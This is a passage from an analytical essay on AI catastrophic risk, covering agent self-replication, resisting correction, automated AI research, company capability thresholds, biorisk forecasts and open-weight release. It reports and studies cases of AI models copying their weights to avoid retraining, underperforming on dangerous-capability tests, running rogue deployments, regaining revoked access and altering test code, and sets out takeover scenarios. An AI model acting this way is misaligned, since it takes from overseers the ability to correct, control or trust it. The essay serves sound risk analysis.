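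These tests were much easier than spreading across the internet. The researchers built the target computers with a single simple flaw and no active defences, told the agents which computers to attack, and made sure those computers had chips powerful enough to run the model. Few computers on the internet have such chips. Air and colleagues think that finding computers that are both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle at present. The results are good evidence that a model can carry out the copying, but only weak evidence about how far it would get outside a test.

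Like an outbreak of disease, a population of agents grows if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before people remove it. With a 6% chance of success per attempt, the rate for one of the open-weight models at the third machine in a chain, a copy would need about 17 attempts to average one new copy. With a 33% chance, it would need only three. Each successful replication took between 30 minutes and an hour, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. At present, the chance of success against a typical computer on the internet may be close to zero, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough. But if models became good at finding suitable targets, defenders who took ten days to notice would be far too slow.

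People could shrink the population without finding every copy at once. They could remove copies faster than the survivors replaced them, fix the flaws that agents exploited, or make suitable computers harder to reach. A few copies might still survive for years, just as some diseases persist long after they stop causing epidemics.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, are less optimistic because they think a population of copies would evolve. Copies that were better at hiding, earning money or resisting interference would outlast the others, and the population would become harder to control over time. This requires the copies to differ in ways that they pass on. In the Palisade tests, every copy had the same weights and instructions, so selection had very little variation to act on. Agents that could retrain themselves, or even rewrite their own instructions, would vary much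 more. Grey and Segerie's argument is therefore strongest for agents that can also do AI research.

Developers have mostly stopped using replication to decide when they need stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has dropped it from the relevant thresholds. One reason is that replication sets quite a low bar. Most adults could learn to rent a server, and that would not make them a threat to civilisation. The low bar was still useful for ruling out danger, because while models could not keep themselves running at all, nobody had to worry much about what a population of them might do. Now that models can manage some of the steps, developers need another reason to think that an escaped model would be harmless.

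### Resisting correction

An agent running where it should not may still be easy to stop. An agent resists correction when it acts to prevent people from stopping or changing it, for example by hiding, making backups or tampering with the systems that monitor it. People might then know what the agent was doing but be unable to stop it, or they might never find out.

There is some evidence that models can behave like this under the right conditions. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and others further trained Claude 3 Opus on documents implying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity to copy its weights elsewhere, the model did so in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without the documents. The experimenters had arranged both the motive and the opportunity, so we can infer little from these figures about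 how often a model would do this in ordinary use. However, the experiment does show that a model can treat retraining as something to avoid.

A model might also resist by deliberately underperforming on tests for dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no models reasoning about doing this. In a few cases, however, models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. The search relied on what the models wrote while working, so it would have missed a model that underperformed without writing down why.

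METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tries to assess the danger inside AI companies more directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very robust against attempts to find and stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

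The companies had some influence over what the public learned from this, since any of them could have pulled out without METR disclosing it, and they could redact private information. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor particularly relevant. Its conclusion is still the best independent one available for that period. The events of July fit it fairly well, since many agents acted without permission for days but did not survive a determined attempt to shut them down.

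Poor stealth may be part of the reason. METR (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when the results were easy to check, but were significantly worse at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an opponent would do. An agent needs all three to resist people who are actively looking for it. These weaknesses are a major reason that agency failures are currently recoverable, and nobody has shown that they will last.

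Correction also depends on people choosing to act. In June, OpenAI's staff received an alert, correctly traced it to the test and could have stopped the test, but left it running. Stopping it would have caused them far less disruption than a government would face if it had to switch off agents that ran hospitals, payments and power grids. An agent might avoid correction without resisting if people depended on it too much to switch it off.

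### Automating AI research

A model that automates AI research could speed up progress in every ability, including AI research itself. If each generation of models builds the next one faster than people could have, the time available for testing gets shorter as the systems get more capable.

Most of the evidence on how far AI has automated AI research comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some scepticism. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

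These two findings are more compatible than they may seem. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly, and the staff who used to do it moved on to the rest. Research would then take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace in this way, AI would have to take over at least half of the work, and taking over 90% would make research ten times as fast. The calculation is crude, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, and because some work consists of waiting for experiments that take the same time whoever runs them. But it shows why a rapid rise in the share of automated work can have a modest effect on speed at first and a much larger one later.

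A doubling is also roughly what Anthropic's own threshold for AI research requires. On the company's evidence, it has not yet crossed that threshold.

In *Research acceleration*, also from September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI both set this goal and measured whether it had met it. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help may be very useful, but it cannot direct research on its own. METR's finding that agents do best when their work is easy to check also suggests this, because researchers often don't know whether an idea was worth pursuing until long after they have chosen it.

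Suppose a model helped to train its successor and, by accident or design, passed on a tendency to deceive its testers. The successor might perform well and reach the market without anyone noticing the fault. People could still withdraw it and train another, as long as they later discovered the fault and had a way of checking that did not rely on the faulty model. This would be harder if the same family of models wrote the training code, designed the tests and reviewed the results.

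Automated research would also make escaped agents more dangerous, because they could use it to improve themselves. They would still need computing power for experiments, and with a few thousand chips they would probably fall behind developers who had millions. Their best way to keep up might be to steal the developers' discoveries. But they would not need the staff, offices and salaries that help the authorities to find a human research group of similar size.

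### When people could no longer recover

Suppose 100,000 copies of an AI agent had escaped and were paying for themselves through fraud. Nobody could recall them, but people would still run the governments, power stations and chip factories. People could keep restricting the agents' income and hardware, and use better-controlled AI systems to look for them. Humanity has never got rid of organised crime either, but it can still make decisions about its future.

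Grey and Segerie describe a "point of no return", after which people can no longer restore their oversight of a replicating system, and treat it as an existential risk. This seems to conflate losing control of some AI systems with losing control of humanity's future. An escape would lead to the loss of humanity's future only if the agents became able to prevent people from acting against them. They might gain that ability by improving themselves, or by enlisting other AI systems that people already relied on for defence, a route to takeover that Carlsmith describes.

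In either case, the failure becomes unrecoverable when the agents can defeat every human attempt to correct them, which is nearly the same as holding a decisive strategic advantage. Autonomous agency therefore doesn't seem to add a new kind of critical try. It adds a series of failures on the way to the original one, in which agents exceed their permissions, spread, or hide for a while, but people can still bring them under control. Calling each of these a small critical try would stretch the term, since people get to try again afterwards.

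The timing of the original try is less clear. If AI agents escape, the try could come long before the final outcome, as with the release of an unstoppable organism. Agents too weak to take over on the day they escaped might have a good chance of becoming strong enough over the next five years, with nobody able to stop them in the meantime. One could reply that such agents already had a decisive strategic advantage, because they could take over if they were patient. The disagreement is then mostly about how long an attempt may last. In practice, a developer should judge a model partly by what its copies might become after an escape, which no test of its present abilities can fully measure.

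Small failures could also matter later if people missed them. In July, material left behind by earlier agents helped agents running a different OpenAI model regain high-level access to an internal system. OpenAI found out and rebuilt the system. If a model had instead quietly weakened its successor's safety training, there might have been no visible damage, and people would have gone into a much more dangerous test with a fault they did not know about. They could correct the fault only if they noticed it before the successor became too strong to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 came only three months after Opus 4.5, and the earliest of Anthropic's breaches went without public disclosure for about as long.

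## Which threshold comes first, and how far apart

The argument for several critical tries assumes that AI systems reach dangerous levels in biology, cyber and autonomous agency at noticeably different times. Company announcements are the best dated record of these crossings. Companies declared the lower levels first in biology, but as of early December 2026, cyber was the only domain in which any company had declared its highest level.

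### What companies have declared

| Date | Company and model | Level | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, an older safety level, because of biological and similar weapons | Precaution |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber | Precaution |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 in biology and chemistry | Treated as reached |
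| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | Test results |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | Test results |
| Not declared by early December 2026 | OpenAI | Critical in biology and chemistry; Critical in AI self-improvement | |
| Not declared by early December 2026 | Anthropic | CB-2 in biology and chemistry; the AI research threshold | |

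OpenAI first applied its High level to biology, then to cyber less than seven months later, and to AI self-improvement, its name for AI research ability, a little over nine months after that. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the latest of these ratings. The gaps between the capabilities themselves may have been quite different. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says only that the company decided to "treat" the launch as High, and it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI also calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has publicly released at High in AI self-improvement, so it may have used an earlier one internally.

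The same level also differs in severity between domains. A model at High in biology could help someone kill thousands of people, whereas one at High in AI self-improvement is as useful to OpenAI's researchers as a good engineer, which harms nobody directly. Critical in cyber covers attacks that people could probably recover from, while Critical in biology comes closer to harm they could not recover from. Although cyber reached Critical first, another domain may be nearer to an unrecoverable outcome.

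The companies also sometimes change the levels, so a row added to the table next year may not measure the same thing as the rows above it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in the same month that OpenAI was revising its framework, although OpenAI was still rating models under the April 2025 version in late October.

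It also takes time for a dangerous ability to spread beyond the first model that has it. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI released a second model that reached its Critical threshold for cyber within two months of Astra, at a tenth of Astra's price per unit of text. It kept Astra's protections on the new model. But the risk of misuse may depend more on when many people can afford an ability, or get it without safeguards, than on when a company first announces it.

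### A forecast for biology

In the second half of 2025, a forecaster on an online forum published median dates of late 2025 for AI systems helping novices acquire and use known biological weapons, late 2026 for helping experts develop new ones, and early 2028 for helping novices develop new ones. The forecaster matched the first two steps to the official levels of the time, which roughly correspond to OpenAI's High and Critical and to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2.

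It is hard to say whether the first date was right. OpenAI and Anthropic had already adopted precautionary safeguards by then, but the forecaster thought models were still a few months away from substantially helping novices. One proposed criterion was that a tenth of non-experts could make an influenza virus with AI's help. The participants who used AI in the trial by Hong and colleagues fell short of that, but their models dated from mid-2025 and were older than those available that winter.

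The forecaster based the second date on the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. GPT-5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes, and this length was doubling roughly every four months. Two doublings would take it past eight hours by April 2026. Models can complete 80% of tasks only if the tasks are about a quarter as long, so the length for 80% success would need two more doublings and would pass eight hours in December. The forecaster guessed that a model that could complete 80% of eight-hour tasks could help experts with original biological research.

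The software part of the forecast was, if anything, too cautious. METR put the 50% time horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The biological part has been slower to come true. Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI said in the same month that it was beginning to prepare for its Critical level in biology and had started to work out four detailed scenarios. The forecast for late 2026 looks slightly early by the official levels, but it may be right by its own looser wording, because Anthropic already thought in June that Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work on a novel weapon. The forecaster admitted not knowing how much help should count as significant.

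Using software to predict biology makes sense only if the two abilities rise together, and in 2026 they seem to have come apart somewhat.

### One general ability or several

Researchers look for a general ability using factor analysis, which calculates how much of the variation in many models' scores on many tests a single number for each model could account for. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (David Ilić, 2023) applied it to 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) used a closely related method and found that the main component accounted for about 80%, and three components together for about 97%. However, *Revealing the structure of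 language model capabilities* (Ryan Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three separate factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

These results support the view that the domains will develop together, but less strongly than the percentages suggest, because the samples include both very weak and very strong models. If children aged five to eighteen were tested in spelling, arithmetic and sprinting, one factor would explain most of the results, because older children are better at all three. But the best speller in a class is not necessarily its fastest runner. The capability thresholds concern the strongest models at a given moment, which are like children in a single class. The tests also consisted of questions and computer tasks, so they did not measure practical laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive.

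Greg Burnham of Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that a general factor could arise because skills generalise from one area to another, or because developers are working on every area at once. In the second case, a developer could deliberately separate the domains, for instance by leaving dangerous biology out of the training data.

The order and spacing of the thresholds matter for policy because a limit on one general measure of capability would work best if all the dangerous abilities rose with it. OpenAI recently proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems may become, based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't reflect the improvement that models get from reasoning step by step.

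Even if every threshold depended on the same single ability, the time between crossing two of them would be the extra ability the later one requires, divided by the speed of progress. If a biological threshold needed two more years of progress than a cyber threshold, and progress became 1.9 times as fast, the gap would shrink to about 13 months.

### How much research is speeding up

METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It found that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR thought most of the increase was due to AI and saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

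This is probably the best outside evidence on the subject, but it has serious limits. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate also depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and only 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, so either they were exaggerating or something other than their own work now limits research.

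People disagree about whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold for AI research, which is roughly twice the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 has not reached it. Mowshowitz objects that the company can't be confident of this after METR's report, though he notes that METR's figure refers to a later internal model. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024, so its figure doesn't directly show whether Anthropic has passed the threshold. If progress was slower before then, the case for Cotra's view is stronger. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports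 that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised to publish the company's own analysis.

### Why biology may lag behind

Faster AI research should help most where a model can quickly find out whether it is right. A model can test an attack on a software flaw and see the result within minutes. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI used its specialised security model to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. In biology, a test may take weeks because cells and viruses need time to grow, and a failed experiment often does not show what went wrong.

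There is also much less data for testing biological risks than cyber risks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's cyber tests covers 1,829 published software flaws, and that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of using 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether a model can predict the outcome of biological experiments it could not have read about. The tests have different purposes, so the numbers don't measure difficulty. But companies can generate more software problems whenever they like, whereas somebody had to do each of those 21 experiments in a laboratory.

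OpenAI has also rated the same weights differently in cyber and biology. GPT-Rosalind-6, its model for approved biological laboratories, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated it Critical in cyber and only High in biology. The evidence for the High rating was mixed, since the model passed the mark for High on only three of four tests, even though OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer to allow for knowledge that safety training might hide.

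GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, shows a similar imbalance. It reached a new level in AI self-improvement, and Mowshowitz describes a huge jump on a test of speeding up the training of a small language model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no comparable jump in biology, where some results improved and others got worse. But another outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biology. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the biological tests and performed below its ability on them. If he is right, the gap between the domains is smaller than the ratings suggest, and the biological threshold is closer.

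Biology could also catch up if AI systems learned to do more of it without experiments, or ran many automated laboratories at once. On present evidence, though, AI seems more likely to reach the top level in biology months or a few years after cyber than at almost the same time. Faster AI research will shorten the gap but probably not close it, because it speeds up thinking much more than cell growth.

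### Why a shorter gap is not simply worse

More time between thresholds could do harm as well as good. If *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* is right, people would be in biological danger the whole time before an AI system able to control the world arrives. Slow progress would prolong that danger, while fast progress would leave less time to make the system safe.

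Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an unrecoverable biological disaster is 0.05% in each year of the dangerous period. Hurrying to shorten that period from ten years to two would reduce the total risk from about 0.5% to 0.1%, or by 0.4 percentage points. This would be worthwhile only if losing eight years of alignment research raised the chance of a permanent AI takeover by less than that. Anyone who thinks takeover is a serious possibility will find this hard to believe. Hurrying looks better to people who think takeover is very unlikely, but according to the essay, they usually expect slow progress, and the biological danger would last longest if progress were slow.

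The example assumes that the yearly danger stays the same however fast science moves. This is reasonable once people have the dangerous knowledge, because each year gives somebody another opportunity to use it. Before then, the danger depends more on which discoveries people make than on how many years pass. Slowing down at that stage mostly postpones the dangerous period and gives governments more time to prepare. The author partly accepts this, granting that AI might make each discovery safer while making each year more dangerous. So the trade-off is a strong argument against slowing down during the dangerous period, but a weak one against slowing down before it begins.

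Some delays may reduce both risks. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment standards and protect its model weights better. With the invented numbers above, six more weeks of biological danger would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the risk. Better protection of the weights might reduce that risk by more, since a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards.

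### How progress in one domain affects the others

A company may keep a biologically dangerous model away from the public for years, but only if nobody steals it. Google's assumption that the people most likely to misuse such a model would be bad at stealing it gets weaker as AI makes hacking easier. A group with neither hackers nor virologists might use one model to steal a biologically dangerous one, and the date when the biological threshold is crossed in practice would then depend on computer security. An AI system might also steal a model itself. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that research agents could have opportunities to obtain passwords or model weights.

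Automated research links the domains more closely still, because it can raise every ability at once. It can also make safety tests less reliable. OpenAI describes how a model doing research could alter a test's code or results in work that looked ordinary and caused no immediate harm. If that happened to a biological test, the company might not know that its model had crossed the threshold, and nobody could then use the time between thresholds to prepare.

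An agent may also make up for weakness in one domain with strength in another. If it could not do laboratory work, it could pay someone who did not know the purpose to do it. If it could not come up with original ideas, it might steal unpublished ones. Each substitution would lower the skill the agent needed in any single domain, but it would also add a step at which the plan could fail or someone could become suspicious, and agents have so far been poor at stealth.

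### Whether takeover could come first

Combined abilities across these domains might let an AI system take over before any single domain reached a point from which humanity could not recover. Cyberattacks alone probably never reach that point, and for autonomous agency that point is almost the same as takeover. So the main question is whether the ability to take over would come before a pathogen or other organism that could end humanity by itself.

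Takeover requires less biological capability than extinction does, because the disease would not have to reach every remote island. An AI agent with a disease that could kill ten million people might use it as a threat, or release it to keep governments busy, while it broke into their networks and persuaded or paid people to help. But the agent would also need strategic judgement and the ability to resist attempts to shut it down, neither of which someone would need to release an unstoppable organism.

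Which threshold comes first may depend on how fast AI research moves compared with laboratory science. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought in 2024 that creating them was at least ten years away. If automated research produced an AI system with good strategic judgement by 2029, an AI takeover could easily come first, and biology would be only one of the system's tools. If AI research slowed down while biologists kept making discoveries, an organism capable of unrecoverable harm could arrive many years before any AI system able to take over.

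## Several attempts, continuous exposure and the total risk

Humanity has to get past all of the thresholds, whichever comes first. A short calculation shows how much danger the earlier attempts add and how much people would have to learn from them to offset that danger.

### A simple model

Suppose AI systems cross a dangerous threshold once in each domain. Let f be the probability of a serious failure in that domain, such as a large epidemic or an escape by AI agents, and let u be the probability that such a failure is unrecoverable. The domain then produces an unrecoverable outcome with probability f × u. The probability of surviving all three domains is

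(1 − f₁u₁) × (1 − f₂u₂) × (1 − f₃u₃).

Nobody has measured these quantities, so all the inputs below are illustrative.

| Domain | f | u | f × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Cyber | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Autonomous agency | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

In this example, cyber failures are common but people can nearly always repair the damage, while half of the failures in autonomous agency are final. The probability of survival is 0.998 × 0.999 × 0.85, or 84.7%. Autonomous agency alone would give 85%, so the other two tries add very little danger. They could still be valuable as practice. If their lessons cut the f for autonomous agency from 0.30 to 0.20, the probability of survival rises to 89.7%.

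If half of all biological failures are unrecoverable, which is more plausible for something like mirror bacteria than for a known virus, survival falls to 80.7% without the lessons and 85.4% with them. The lessons raise survival by 4.7 percentage points, nearly as much as before. But almost all of that gain only offsets the 4.3 points by which biological and cyber risks together lower survival.

### When earlier tries are good news

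The break-even point is the value of f for autonomous agency that brings survival back to 85%, the level it would have without the earlier tries. With the original inputs, 0.998 × 0.999 × (1 − 0.5f) = 0.85, so f is about 0.295. People would only have to learn enough to reduce f by half a percentage point. With the more dangerous biology, 0.95 × 0.999 × (1 − 0.5f) = 0.85, so f has to fall to about 0.209, a cut of nearly a third.

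Having several attempts is therefore good news only if people can recover from most early failures and what they learn helps with later attempts.

The lessons are also easy to count twice. Somebody who puts f at 0.30 for autonomous agency may already have assumed that developers will learn from earlier accidents. In that case, lowering f to 0.20 because of those accidents would be a mistake, and the right answer would still be 84.7%.

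People may also learn little until something goes wrong. With the original inputs, there is a 45% chance (0.9 × 0.5) that neither biology nor cyber fails. If people learn only from failures, f stays at 0.30 in those cases, and overall survival is 87.5%. The improvement is then a little over half of that in the simple calculation.

### Links between the tries

Multiplying fixed probabilities assumes that the tries are independent, so that what happens in one domain does not affect the chances in another. The example with lessons relaxes this assumption in one respect, and it is probably false in others.

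Careless companies are likely to be careless in every domain, but this affects the total risk less than one might expect. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. The chance of an unrecoverable failure is 1% in biology and 5% in autonomous agency in the careful world, and 9% and 25% in the careless world. The average risks are the same as in the example with the more dangerous biology. The chance of survival is less than half a percentage point higher than in that example, because the two failures are more likely to happen together.

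Damage from one failure could matter more. An epidemic that left governments weak and distracted might raise the f for autonomous agency from 0.30 to 0.50. With the original inputs, this would lower survival by about one percentage point, nearly four times the direct reduction from biology and cyber.

The model also allows only one attempt in each domain. If five developers each built a system able to take over, and each faced an independent 15% chance of an unrecoverable failure, the chance of surviving all five would be 44%. That chance could be much higher if the developers shared methods that worked, or if the first safe systems helped people contain later ones.

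### Misuse as continuous exposure

The idea of a try suits takeover fairly well, because at some point a developer runs a system that is strong enough to take over. Misuse has no such moment, because once a model can help people start an epidemic, anyone with access can decide to use it for that in that year or any later one. The person who eventually misuses the model may still be at school in the first year, so a first year without an attack is only mild evidence about the tenth.

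The people involved also differ from one another much more than copies of a model do. RAND (2026) argues that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, while a well-funded group or a state is more likely to be deterred by higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught.

A yearly rate describes misuse better because the danger continues from year to year. If the chance of a disaster each year is p, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

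### The forecast for epidemics

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% under several assumptions about AI, including that a model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

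Over ten years, a rate of 0.3% adds up to a risk of about 3%, and a rate of 1.5% to about 14%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind the survey, reports in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists on the virology test by April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030.

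The institute's next survey counts against putting the current risk at 1.5% a year. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts a slightly broader question, which also covered outbreaks that cause a trillion dollars of damage. The median answer was again 0.3%, although models had passed the virology test by then, so people seem to have worried less about models passing a written test once it had happened than when it was hypothetical. The median fell to 0.2%, or about 2% over ten years, after the respondents learned that AI had not helped novices to finish the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues. They would have raised it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

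Righetti's figures are lower, but they cover only epidemics caused by a lone terrorist. He estimated that the yearly chance of one might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled another 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also gave significant help with planning an attack. Over ten years, the risk would rise from 1% to about 6%. Righetti also worked on the institute's 2025 survey, so the two sets of figures are not fully independent.

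Estimates varied enormously around all of these medians. In the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the initial yearly risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more. Over a decade, a yearly risk of 0.005% amounts to one chance in 2,000, and a yearly risk of 1% to nearly one in ten.

The ten-year figures also assume a constant rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the same assumption to convert forecasts for 2100 into yearly rates, and cautions that one yearly figure can average over very different situations. Someone might estimate a yearly risk of 1.5% because they think there is a 10% chance that the true rate is 15% and a 90% chance that it is close to zero. Their ten-year estimate should then be about 8%, because the danger never appears in most of the cases they imagine.

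### From epidemics to unrecoverable outcomes

The illustrative f of 0.10 for biology lies between the two ten-year risks from the 2025 survey, but the u of 0.02 is probably too high for an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* lists forecasts from people with outstanding forecasting records, who put the chance of a biological catastrophe by 2100 at about 1% and the chance of extinction from one at 0.01% or less. This implies that at most one catastrophe in a hundred would cause extinction, and the forecasts were about catastrophes that kill far more than 100,000 people. Biorisk experts, however, generally gave higher figures for both catastrophe and extinction in a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

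Even a tiny yearly risk becomes serious if it never falls. A 0.01% chance of an unrecoverable disaster each year adds up to 9.5% over a thousand years. If the same risk shrinks by a tenth every year, the total over all future time is only about 0.1%. With continuous exposure, then, continuing to make later years safer matters more than getting through the first. People have more opportunity to do this than with a takeover, since most attacks will fail or do limited damage, and each can reveal weaknesses in the defences.

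### Why open-weight release is permanent

The experts in the 2025 survey thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Their estimate fell back to 0.4% if companies protected their models against users who try to get round the safeguards and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. Over ten years, the total risk would be about 12% without these measures and 4% with them. But the scenario with safeguards also required the most capable models to stay closed, so it does not show what screening could achieve once people had an equally capable open-weight model.

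A company that keeps its model's weights private can still strengthen safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model after release. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes Anthropic's discovery of possible weapons work by scientists partly to the company running its own models, which lets it see how people use them. Anthropic then used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights permanently gives up all these options.

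Suppose, for illustration, that one model raised the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. If its developer noticed the increase after two years and withdrew the model, the ten-year risk would be about 5%. If the developer had published the weights, it could not withdraw them, and the ten-year risk would be about 14% unless other defences improved.

Built-in refusals do little to change this. In 2026, Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, and her colleagues tested several open-weight models. They found that the models' capabilities were comparable to those of leading closed models, and that removing the safeguards was cheap and easy. Guerra assumes that people will also find ways around any single safeguard on closed models.

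Few developers seem to look for these problems before they publish. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four ways of testing for the particular risks of open weights and reviews 37 model families released since the start of 2025. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

There is a serious case for openness, especially in cyber. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate with closed models, but switched to an open-weight model because the closed models' safeguards mistook their work for an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety,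 it didn’t* replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on how quickly people can repair the damage. The argument for openness is therefore much weaker for biology than for cyber.

### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed ones by several months. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. For each day, it measured how long it had been since the best closed model was no better than the best open one, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Requiring the open model to score higher raised the lag to six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes hold back their strongest closed models.

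In July, AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in cyber, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June. It performed about as well as closed models from February on short tasks, and about as well as one from the previous November on long simulated attacks. By October the best open model was GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a cyber lag of six to seven months, so it is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing.

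A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reports that when CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, a later open model, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. AISI thinks the July lag does not predict how soon open models will repeat the big advances that closed models made in April. If a lag of four to seven months did hold for GPT-6 Astra, an open model with similar cyber abilities would arrive between January and April 2027, which is consistent with what British officials expect.

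These lags are for cyber or for AI in general. AISI warns against applying its figure to other abilities, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability to everyone. During this time people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

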